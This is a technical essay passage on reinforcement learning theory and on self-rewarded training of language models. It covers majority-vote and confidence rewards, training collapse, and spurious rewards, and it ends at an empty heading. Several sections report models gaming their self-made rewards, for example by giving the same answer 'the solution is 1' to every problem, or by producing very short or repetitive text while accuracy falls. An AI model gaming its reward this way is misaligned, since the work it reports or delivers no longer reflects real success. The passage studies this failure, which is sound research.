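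These are worst cases that the researchers built deliberately, and they don't imply that ordinary tasks take as long. But for tasks with many situations, the 2020 guarantee from Mei and colleagues also assumes that training starts in every situation with some positive probability. They show that without this condition, a policy can settle permanently on a bad action in a situation where training never starts, if nothing else leads there. Ruthenis's varied training would provide the missing starts, but the chess program that never exposes its king doesn't get them if every game begins from the usual position.

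An *entropy bonus* instead changes the objective by adding to the reward a multiple $\tau$ of the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. With the exact gradient, convergence is eventually exponential rather than $1/t$, but the policy converges to a mixture. In the example with A and B, it would choose B 99.3 percent of the time for $\tau = 0.1$ and only 73 percent for $\tau = 0.5$. The bonus would also pull a harmless habit back towards an even split, which reward alone doesn't do.

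An entropy bonus helps less in escaping a strong habit. When B starts at 1 percent, a bonus with $\tau = 0.1$ makes its log-odds grow about 1.9 times as fast, but the rate is still proportional to $p$. Mei and colleagues also point out that an entropy bonus ignores what the agent doesn't know. It encourages two equally rare actions by the same amount, even if the agent has tried one a thousand times and the other never. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* reports that a log barrier, which penalizes very small probabilities more strongly, reduces the number of updates from exponential to polynomial.

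### When the algorithm sees only what the policy tries

Real training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts. If B starts with a probability of 1 percent, 92 percent of batches of eight rollouts contain no example of it, so those batches provide no evidence that B gets a higher reward.

In the simplest sampled version of policy gradient, with one rollout per update and a learning rate of 1, a rollout that chooses A lowers the log-odds of B by $p$, and a rollout that chooses B raises them by $2(1-p)$. In a typical hundred rollouts at $p = 0.01$, the single success of B adds 1.98 to its log-odds, and the 99 successes of A subtract about 0.99. The log-odds of B still rise on average, but A's successes cancel half of the increase.

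The loop is self-limiting, though, because each success of A lowers B's probability by less as B becomes rarer. If A came up every time, the probability of B after $n$ rollouts would be about $1/(100+n)$. The chance of never trying B would then be about 50 percent over the next 100 rollouts and 1 percent over the next 10,000, and it would keep falling towards zero, so the policy eventually tries B again. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this method still converges to the best action, meaning that the probability of falling short by any given amount tends to zero.

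Faster methods can lose this protection. *Natural policy gradient* removes the factor $p$ that made the exact gradient slow. With exact rewards, it adds each action's reward to that action's score, so B would take about 14 units of time, instead of 1,013, to rise from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. In the sampled version, the algorithm divides the reward by the probability of the action it chose and adds the result to that action's score. Each success of A then lowers the log-odds of B by at least 0.5, however rare B already is.

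The probability of B now shrinks geometrically as long as the learner keeps choosing A. At a learning rate of 1, a learner that starts out choosing A and B equally often has about a 24 percent chance of never trying B. If B starts at 1 percent, that chance is about 97 percent. Mei and colleagues proved in 2021 that under this method every action, including the worst, has a positive probability of becoming the only one the learner chooses. They describe the cause as a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating. Larger batches of a fixed size don't remove the problem.

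They measure this tendency with a *committal rate*. If an algorithm samples the same action forever and the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks like $t^{-\alpha}$, its committal rate is $\alpha$. The rate is 1 for plain policy gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient. When it is above 1, the probabilities of trying something else add up to a finite number, so the learner may never try anything else. The threshold resembles the one that Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès found for their learner with shrinking steps.

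Any algorithm that learns only from its own samples, with no outside information about which action is best, can therefore either be certain of reaching the best action, with a shortfall that shrinks no faster than $1/t$, or converge faster and risk getting stuck. The result assumes rewards without noise, and Mei and colleagues leave open how much of it holds with noisy ones. The theorem shows that getting stuck is possible, but not that it is common in practice. Natural policy gradient is the prototype for TRPO and PPO, two popular training algorithms, but they aren't identical to it, and PPO has worked very well on hard tasks such as handling objects with a robot hand.

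The tendency to commit depends partly on the *baseline*, a number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward before the update. If A's reward is 0.5, trying A makes A more probable with a baseline of 0.3 and less probable with a baseline of 0.7. Researchers used to value baselines mainly for reducing noise in the updates. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares pairs of baselines that produce equally noisy updates and finds that learners with the lower baseline commit to an action, while those with the higher one tend to shift away from actions they have just tried. With the baseline that minimizes noise, natural policy gradient can settle on a worse policy, while some higher baselines guarantee that it reaches the best one.

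*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reaches a more favourable result for a common baseline, the policy's own average reward. When the policy picks B 1 percent of the time, this average is 0.505, so a success with A counts as −0.005 and the update slightly favours B. With this baseline, sampled natural policy gradient does reach the best policy. But the exact average includes the reward for B, which a learner that has never tried B doesn't know.

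A common substitute in training language models is the average reward of the batch. If all eight rollouts choose A, each one's reward equals the average, so the habit doesn't change until a rollout chooses B. This takes about 13 batches on average if each rollout has a 1 percent chance of choosing B, and about 125 if the chance is 0.1 percent.

### Stopping too soon can be the right decision

The economist Michael Rothschild showed in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) that even a learner who experiments optimally can settle on the worse option for good. His learner is a shopkeeper who doesn't know how customers respond to different prices. The shopkeeper learns from each sale or lost sale, but testing a price that turns out badly costs money. Eventually the shopkeeper keeps to one price, which has a positive probability of being the wrong one.

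A smaller example shows why. One option always pays 0.5. Another pays 1 with some unknown probability and otherwise nothing, and the learner initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The true probability is 60 percent, so the second option is better. Suppose its first two trials fail, which happens 16 percent of the time. The learner now expects it to pay 0.25 on average. If the learner values each payment at 90 percent of the one before, another trial isn't worth the expected loss, even if it would reveal the true probability. The learner switches to the safe option and stays with it, because that option provides no further information about the other one.

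A more patient learner would experiment for longer and make this mistake less often, but it would give up some reward while experimenting. The entrenched choice was also reasonable given the evidence the learner had. Entrenchment therefore doesn't show that training has malfunctioned.

The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described a related bias, the *hot stove effect*, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones as well. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5 every time, while option B gives 1.2 or nothing with equal probability, an average of 0.6. If learners try each option once and then stay with whichever has done better so far, half of them abandon B after a single trial. Those who got 1.2 from B keep choosing it, so they soon find out if it is worse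 than it looked.

Experience therefore corrects overestimates much more reliably than underestimates. This supports Ruthenis's view for habits the agent overrated, because it keeps repeating them and sees the results, but it doesn't support the expectation that the agent will discover what it is missing. The agent is most likely to miss options that have variable results or need practice, because a first attempt at them can easily look bad.

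### Language models with a correct checker

Language models provide a large-scale test of the same question. Many developers train them on maths and programming problems with a *verifier*, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code on a set of tests. If the verifier is correct and the model can't interfere with it, the reward is external validation, so any narrowing must come from a sampling loop or from ordinary learning.

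These models do lose variety as they train. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy falls sharply early in training unless developers intervene. They fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and training set. Performance rises as entropy falls, and when no entropy is left it can't exceed $b - a$. They explain the fall by the fact that the fragments of text that bring above-average reward tend to be those the model already favours. Reinforcing a rare fragment would instead increase entropy, just as entropy in the example with A and B rises until B reaches 50 percent.

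A model that has learned the right method should use it consistently, so falling entropy isn't necessarily bad. A better test is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and another in 2 percent. After training, it solves the first in 95 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 26 to 47.5 percent, but its average pass@256 falls from above 99 percent to 50 because it can no longer solve the second problem.

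Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after training with verifiers on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them when given many. Training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, and it narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

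A model can sometimes reach the right final answer by guessing. In the AIME, a maths competition often used for such tests, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but it makes results at very large values of $k$ harder to interpret.

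Longer training gave a different result. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Their measures to preserve variety included a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, which they periodically replaced with a more recent one. The trained model had a higher pass@k than the original across a wide range of $k$, and solved some kinds of problem that the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weak. On some tasks where it already did well, mainly in maths, pass@k at high $k$ still stagnated or fell.

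*ProRL* is the best evidence here for Ruthenis's claim about varied training, since practice on one kind of problem can raise the probability of a useful step in another. But the developers changed the training length, the task mixture and the protection of entropy together, so their result doesn't show that a correct reward and enough time would have been sufficient. A model that has stopped finding a rare solution may have replaced it with a more reliable one, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured doesn't prove entrenchment on every problem where it appears. Only the problems the model no longer solves at all count against the view that external reward wears bad habits away.

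## The view that models can usefully reward themselves

A verifier needs a known answer or a set of tests, and many problems have neither. Experts can write answers, but that is expensive, and fewer people can solve the harder problems. Some researchers therefore let language models compute their own rewards. They argue that a model can often tell a good answer from a bad one even when it can't reliably produce a good one, and that training can use this judgement to improve its answers.

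### Checking can be easier than solving

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they could check 89 × 97 in a minute. Language models may likewise be better at judging their own answers than at producing them, a difference called the *generation-verification gap*.

One way to measure the gap is to let the model filter its own answers and compare accuracy before and after. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of its answers right. When it checks them, it accepts 80 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong, so 64 percent of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 24 percentage points. Training on the accepted answers can pass some of that improvement on to the policy. The model is a fairly poor judge in this example, since it accepts almost a third of its mistakes,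 but filtering improves accuracy as long as the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Training can also close the gap by removing the mistakes the model catches, so that the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones it accepts. If it comes to accept 80 percent of those too, filtering no longer improves anything. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies the verifier as the bottleneck in self-improvement for a similar reason. When a model repeatedly checks and revises an answer, the scores it gives itself can keep rising while its accuracy does not improve.

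Comparing two answers can be easier than grading one, because the model doesn't need a standard for what counts as good enough. In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B compared its own answers in pairs. Answers that won more comparisons received more reward, and the model received extra reward for judging consistently. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general instructions, rose from 52.4 to 59.9 percent. But another language model judges the answers on that test, so part of the gain may reflect preferences that language models share.

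### Why agreement often tracks correctness

A model can also sort its answers without examining them, by counting how often each one appears. A maths problem usually has one correct final answer and many possible wrong ones, so correct solutions tend to agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers. In 20 rollouts, the right answer comes up about eight times and each wrong answer about twice. The most common answer is then usually correct, even though most of the rollouts are wrong. Developers used this kind of voting to improve accuracy before anyone used it as a reward.

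Voting works much worse when the model's wrong answers tend to be the same. If there are only two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60 percent of the time, the majority of 15 rollouts is right 79 percent of the time. If it picks the right one 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 21 percent of the time. Wu, Tan and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. They have the model choose the label by reflecting on its candidate answers, which helps only if the model picks the right answer more often than the vote does.

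Majority-vote reward gives every rollout the same reward as a correct verifier would when the majority answer is right, but it makes correct rollouts less probable when the majority answer is wrong. On problems the model never solves, a verifier gives every rollout zero, so a method that compares rollouts learns nothing, whereas majority-vote reward still reinforces the most common wrong answer.

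### Training on the majority vote

Self-rewarded training (SRT), a simple method from 2025, rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The model samples several rollouts for each problem, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the label. Rollouts that match it get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the model. The updated model then produces the rollouts, and therefore the labels, for the next batch of problems.

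Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, build on GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares rollouts on the same problem. The strength of the update for rollout $i$ depends on

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all the rollouts being compared. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 42, two answer 36 and one answers 7. The mean reward is 0.625, so each rollout that answered 42 gets about +0.77 and each of the others gets about −1.29. If the right answer was 36, the two correct solutions have just become less probable.

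Models trained with SRT on MATH-12K, a set of maths problems, and on a harder set called DAPO performed about as well early in training as models trained by reinforcement learning with the correct answers. SRT's votes also became more accurate as the model improved, at least for a while, which gave the next round of training better labels. This is the best evidence that a self-reward loop can be useful. Pólya's urn has no such improvement, because early luck there only makes a colour more common.

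Bai and colleagues repeated SRT with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on MATH problems without their answers. Accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 such problems, rose from 61.5 percent to a peak of 79.2 percent, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 0.8 to 12.5 percent. But they used correct answers to find the peak, so a developer without any answers wouldn't have known when to stop.

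Another self-training method produced a smaller but still useful gain on logic puzzles. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports three rounds of training with Google's Gemma 3 4B. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0 to 40.7 percent after the first round, then more slowly to 43.3 and 44.1. Its pass@32, the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts, barely changed, from 78.0 to 78.8 percent. The model became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally, which is valuable to someone who wants one answer. A 12-billion-parameter version that also revised its answers came close to the results of training with correct labels, while the smaller model remained clearly behind.

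### When every problem gets the same answer

On DAPO, SRT's improvement didn't last. Accuracy collapsed suddenly while the model's agreement with itself kept increasing. The outputs had become random strings of text followed by the same final answer to every problem, such as "the solution is 1".

If every rollout answers 1, then 1 is the majority answer and every rollout earns the full reward. A model that solved every problem correctly would earn the same reward, but on hard problems, always answering 1 is much easier to learn. The developers suspected that harder problems speed up the collapse to a fixed answer, and it did come sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH-12K.

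The reward rule was the same during the improvement and the collapse. At first, the model's existing mathematical skill made correct answers agree more often than wrong ones, so rewarding agreement mostly rewarded correct work. Once a fixed answer became common, rollouts could agree without the model solving the problem. The vote then completely failed the test for external validation, because the reward no longer depended on the correct answers.

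In the repetition by Bai and colleagues, the collapse was less extreme.

| Test | Before training | SRT at its best | SRT at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 61.5% | 79.2% | 47.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 34.4% | 38.3% | 28.5% |

The model's final MATH500 score was worse than the untrained model's, but it still solved nearly half of the 500 problems, which it couldn't have done by giving a single fixed answer. Its AIME score stayed well above where it started. Bai and colleagues also saw the training reward eventually fall, whereas a model that gives one answer to everything would keep earning full reward. Their model seems to have become unstable without settling on a template, so "collapse" probably covers more than one kind of failure.

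Bai and colleagues found that taking more votes only delayed the decline, although the best result came from 64 rollouts per problem. This makes sense if the votes share a bias. Extra rollouts make it more certain which answer the model gives most often, but they provide no new evidence about whether that answer is right.

### Training on the test questions

*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (TTRL) applies majority-vote reward to the test questions themselves. The model sees the questions without their answers, takes a majority vote among its own answers to each one, and trains on the results before giving its final answers. This would be useful to someone who only needs to solve a particular batch of difficult problems.

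TTRL has produced strong gains on reasoning tests, but these should be compared with the gains from voting without training. In SRT's experiments, the trained model had a noticeable but limited advantage over the original when both voted over 32 rollouts. Much of the gain from such training therefore seems to come from making one attempt nearly as good as a vote over many. That can still save a lot of computation, because a user of the trained model needs one rollout instead of 32. In another SRT experiment, training on only 30 AIME problems didn't make accuracy collapse, although the model ended up giving a single response to almost every problem.

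### Confidence as a reward

Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers. It can't easily be applied to essays, or to programs that do the same thing in different ways. Other methods instead reward the model for being confident as it writes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training* describes several, including *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next fragment of text are from an even spread. For a vocabulary of $V$ fragments with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_V$, a standard form of this measure is

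$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\frac{1}{V\,p_j}$$

averaged over the whole rollout. With four possible fragments, an even spread scores 0. If one fragment has a probability of 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, the score is about 2.1. A model that tends to hesitate where it is going wrong will therefore give its better solutions a higher reward.

Confidence-based rewards have produced promising gains early in training, but they have the same weakness as votes. A model can raise its self-certainty by solving the problem or just by becoming more confident. Bai and colleagues reran Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as its reward, on MATH problems. The model's reward rose and then fell, and its accuracy on test problems fell too.

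Training a model on self-certainty or low entropy may do wider damage than training it on majority votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares models before and after collapse during maths training. With every self-rewarding method tested, the models did much worse on maths afterwards. Those trained on self-certainty or low entropy also got worse at programming and general exam questions, while the one trained on majority votes did about as well on those as before. The suggested reason is that voting mainly corrupts the final boxed answer and leaves the reasoning before it largely intact. But voting also seemed to do wider damage in tests by Bai and colleagues. Their SRT model's score on a programming test fell from 19.7 percent at its best to 16.1 at the end, and its science scores fell below those of the untrained model. The random text that SRT's developers found also suggests that the reasoning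 doesn't always survive.

A simpler method drops the reward. *Online SFT for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains a model on its own answers, sampled at a low *temperature*, which makes likely fragments even more likely. The model imitates these answers whether they are right or wrong. On six maths tests, this performed about as well as GRPO. Both methods also beat the untrained model at its best temperature, which suggests that some of the gain came from the training. This comparison matters because lowering the temperature already makes the untrained model more accurate on a single attempt, and the training might only have made that setting permanent.

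### Repairs that use no outside signal

If the trouble comes from a model changing the answers it is graded against, developers can set those answers before training. SRT's developers had the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vote on every problem once, then trained against the stored answers. Training was much more stable, and performance was comparable to SRT's. A model that answers 1 to every problem earns very little reward under this scheme, because the stored answers differ from problem to problem. The scheme never corrects mistakes in the stored answers, so it gives up the chance that later votes will be better, but in this comparison that made little difference to performance.

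Another repair is to choose problems on which the votes are more likely to be right. SRT's developers trained on the third of DAPO where the starting model's rollouts agreed most, which they could identify without correct answers. The model kept improving through three passes over these problems and reached about the same level as a model trained with correct answers on all of DAPO. This is good evidence that self-reward can keep working for longer when the model starts out competent. It is less encouraging for the original purpose of self-reward, learning from problems too hard for people to label.

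*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hard problems but relies less on the votes. It weights every answer the model produced by how common it was, so less popular answers aren't simply treated as wrong. If agreement on a problem is low, it cancels the rewards and penalises all the rollouts, which discourages the model from settling on an answer that won by a narrow margin. Problems with high agreement get larger updates.

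With Qwen3-4B-Base and another model of 8 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy by up to 140.7 percent in relative terms on the 2025 AIME and up to 19.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, and came close to the results of training with correct answers. Bai and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 5 percent on that AIME before any training, so a model could more than double its score and still get most of the questions wrong. The penalty also depends on disagreement, so it never applies to a model that already gives the same answer to everything. The method has to prevent the drift well before that point.

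Bai and colleagues instead slow down the answer key. Their method, M-GRPO, keeps a second copy of the network that trails behind the one in training. After each update, the copy's weights become

$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q$$

where $\theta_q$ are the current network's weights and $m$ is a number just below 1. Both networks produce rollouts and vote together, but only the current network's rollouts are rewarded and trained on. A sudden change in the current network therefore has less effect on the labels.

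They also remove rollouts with unusually low entropy before the vote, because these often come from a policy that has become confident too early. For example, if the middle half of a problem's rollouts have entropies between 0.4 and 0.6, the filter discards any rollout below 0.25. The cut-off adapts to each problem, so it doesn't remove confident rollouts merely because the problem is easy.

M-GRPO with this filter finished training at 79.75 percent on MATH500, where SRT had fallen to 47.5, and at 14.6 percent on the 2024 AIME. Bai and colleagues saw no decline during their runs, so this is the clearest demonstration here that a loop with no outside signal can keep its gains to the end of training. However, M-GRPO improved little on SRT's best results. SRT had peaked at 79.2 percent on MATH500, and the difference on AIME was five correct attempts out of 240.

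The protection also may not last indefinitely. With $m = 0.99$, half of the copy's weights come from the last 69 updates, so the copy gradually adopts any lasting change in the current network. The copy also supplies only a quarter of the votes, so it can't outvote the other three quarters if they agree on a wrong answer.

Developers could also reward novelty. Among the rollouts that reach the majority answer, they would give extra reward to those whose reasoning differs most from the rest. This would counteract the loss of variety and make it harder for a single template to dominate. But it wouldn't make the majority answer more likely to be correct, and a model might learn to vary its wording without changing its method.

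A method from August 2026 gets more information out of each vote. A reward of 1 or 0 applies to a whole solution and doesn't show which part went wrong. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) explains how *on-policy self-distillation* addresses this by using the same model as both student and teacher. The teacher is given extra information, usually a correct solution, and produces its own probabilities for each fragment the student wrote. The student learns to match those probabilities without being given the extra information.

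*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) removes the need for the correct solution. Its method, U-OPSD, takes a vote and gives the teacher one of the rollouts that reached the majority answer. The teacher uses it to correct some of the rollouts that disagreed, fragment by fragment. In the earlier example, it would use a solution ending in 42 to correct one ending in 36. The student gets guidance at the points where it made mistakes, which should teach it more than copying the majority solution would. But if 36 was right, the teacher is using a wrong solution, and its corrections lead the student away from a correct one.

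## The view that self-reward only amplifies existing preferences

Majority votes, confidence scores and self-distillation turn a model's own outputs into its training signal. Some researchers conclude that such a signal can't teach a model anything new, and only makes it more confident in the answers it already tended to give. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training*, a 2026 paper by Bingxiang He, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues, makes a detailed case for this view. They call this *sharpening*, or concentrating probability on outputs the model already preferred. Sharpening makes the model more accurate if its preferred answers are mostly right, but makes its mistakes more consistent if they are mostly wrong.

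### What one update does to the odds

The derivation starts from a common training objective, the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ is a rollout, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Some algebra turns the objective into

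$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

With majority-vote reward, $r(y)$ is 1 if a rollout gives the majority answer and 0 otherwise. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the probability before the update and $p'$ after it, then

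$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and the majority answer starts with a share of 0.40. Each update multiplies its odds by about 2.72, so its share rises to 0.64, then 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the correct answer started just behind with a share of 0.35, it would fall to 0.21 after one update and below 0.02 after four. A correct verifier would multiply the correct answer's odds instead.

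The majority answer's share keeps rising because He, Zuo and colleagues measure the penalty at each step from the current policy, so the reference policy changes during training. If they measured it from the starting model throughout, the best policy would give the majority answer a share of 0.64, and more training would not raise it further. But a fixed reference policy limits the share this way only if the penalty is fairly large. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share would still exceed 0.999.

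Rewarding confidence has a similar effect. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of a solution's probability under the reference policy, and $\beta$ is again 1. The formula then squares each probability and rescales the results. Three solutions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

### Where the update leads, and on what assumptions

Theorem 1 in the same paper describes what happens when the majority-vote update repeats. Under two assumptions, the majority answer's share tends to 1, and the remaining share shrinks geometrically, by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per update. The policy approaches

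$$\pi_\infty(y)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(y)/p_0 & \text{if } y \text{ gives the first majority answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $p_0$ is that answer's starting share. The final model gives one answer every time, and reaches it through the same mixture of solutions as before.

The rate applies to idealised training, in which every update reaches the best policy. Even then, it is exact only in the limit. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the remaining share falls from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17, 0.07 and 0.03. The first update multiplies it by 0.59, and the factor gradually approaches $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Real training takes a single gradient step before counting the votes again. If each step covers 1 percent of the distance to the best policy, the remaining share eventually halves about every 109 updates.

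One assumption is that every update raises the majority answer's share. This alone doesn't guarantee that the share approaches 100 percent, because the increases could shrink and the share could level off at, say, 70 percent. The proof therefore also assumes that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 100 percent.

The other assumption is that the majority answer never changes. He, Zuo and colleagues checked this on four maths problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answers stayed the same, and their shares rose from 7–15 percent to at least 98.5 percent within 50 steps. But the majority is unlikely to change with so many rollouts, and most of their training used far fewer.

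With eight votes, an answer with a share of 0.35 beats one with a share of 0.40 about 36 percent of the time, provided no other answer is common enough to win. The less popular answer can therefore take over through early luck, as a colour can in Pólya's urn, and the loop then amplifies an answer other than the one the model initially preferred.

The theorem gives a good reason why self-reward should stop helping, but it also treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain collapse, where a model ends up worse than it started. If every problem kept its first majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the accuracy of the starting model's majority votes, which is usually higher than its accuracy on single attempts. For nearly all the votes to become wrong, the majority answer has to change on many problems. This can happen because the same network answers every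 problem, so an update that favours an answer to one problem may make the same answer more likely on others. The SRT model that answered 1 to everything probably collapsed this way.

### Improvement followed by collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues observed collapse when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems from DAPO. At first, majority-vote reward improved the model's results on three maths competitions at least as much as rewarding correct answers did. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

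They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The model eventually declined under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

All five kinds of self-reward that they tried produced a rise and then a fall, but the models failed in three ways:

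- **Gradual decline.** Models trained on majority votes or self-certainty lasted longest and didn't collapse within one pass through the problems.
- **Very short answers.** A reward equal to the probability of the whole solution favours brevity, because every extra fragment multiplies the total by a number below 1. Ten fragments at 90 percent each have a joint probability of 35 percent, while a hundred have one of about 0.003 percent.
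- **Repetition.** Two rewards based on average uncertainty per fragment led the model to repeat itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so adding more of it lowers the average.

Any one short solution tends to be more probable than any one long solution, so favouring short solutions counts as sharpening. But a preference in this sense has little to do with which answer the model usually gives.

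To find out whether training corrects mistakes, He, Zuo and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, rewarding low uncertainty. They tracked the answer it gave when it always chose the most probable next fragment. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the two runs where the answer became right, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct during training. The model's confidence therefore favoured the right answer even though its most probable fragments led to a wrong one.

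Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had already learned from another model's reasoning stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with correct answers. He, Zuo and colleagues therefore propose the time to collapse as a low-compute way of choosing which model to train. Measuring it requires correct answers, although they claim it doesn't, because they define collapse as the point at which less than 1 percent of the rewards agree with those a correct verifier would give.

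They also conclude that collapse is inevitable. Their evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that ordinary tuning delays collapse but rarely prevents it. M-GRPO is a possible exception. Most of their evidence comes from one small model.

### When the loop does no harm

The same experiments include results that favour self-reward. He, Zuo and colleagues trained the model on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model collapsed when the set had 512 or more problems, but not when it had 32 or 128. Three repetitions of the runs with 32 and 512 problems gave the same results.

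This is surprising, because the model saw each of the 32 problems 600 times and most of the 16,384 problems only once or twice. He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that a small set leads the model to memorise isolated answers without changing how it approaches problems in general. After training on 32 problems, the model had moved less than half as far from its starting policy as after training on 512.

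The loop may also be harmless partly because it stops. An algorithm that compares rollouts has nothing left to reinforce once every rollout on a problem agrees, and with a small set of problems, this happens quickly on all of them.

Training sets are often small when a model trains on its own test questions, as in TTRL. In one run, a model trained on the 40 problems of a 2023 maths competition improved on them and on the 2024 AIME without collapsing. Self-reward is therefore less risky for a developer with a small batch of questions than for one with a large collection.

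He, Zuo and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40 percent of its answers. During training, the vote on these problems very occasionally produced the right label in the early steps, but never after 100 steps. The model became more consistent in its mistakes on these problems, yet its results improved on two competitions it hadn't trained on.

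They saw something similar when they trained on single problems with mostly wrong rewards. The model began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. However, those were the two problems in the earlier set of 25 on which training had changed a wrong answer to a right one. Both problems were already known to respond well to sharpening, so the result doesn't show how often this kind of benefit occurs.

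### Rewards from a coin toss

If training on wrong answers improves a model, the labels can't be the source of the improvement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had already tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rules for giving a reward of 1, including a coin toss. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| Rule for giving a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
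|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| The answer matches the starting model's majority vote | 27.1 points |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| The solution puts some answer in a box | 13.8 points |

A coin flip, like Skinner's clock, can't provide evidence that a strategy works, but rewarding the model at random still produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Rewards based on majority votes did only 5.7 points better than random ones. An early gain from self-reward on a model like this is therefore weak evidence that its votes were informative, unless someone has also tried random rewards.

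The effect was much weaker in other models and on a newer test. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when Shao and colleagues gave them random rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the weaker rules, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

GRPO scores rollouts relative to each other, so rewards assigned by coin toss discourage correct rollouts as often as they encourage them, and on average they neither encourage nor discourage any rollout. The fact that a good model's rollouts are mostly correct, and so receive most of the rewards, therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

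### Competing explanations

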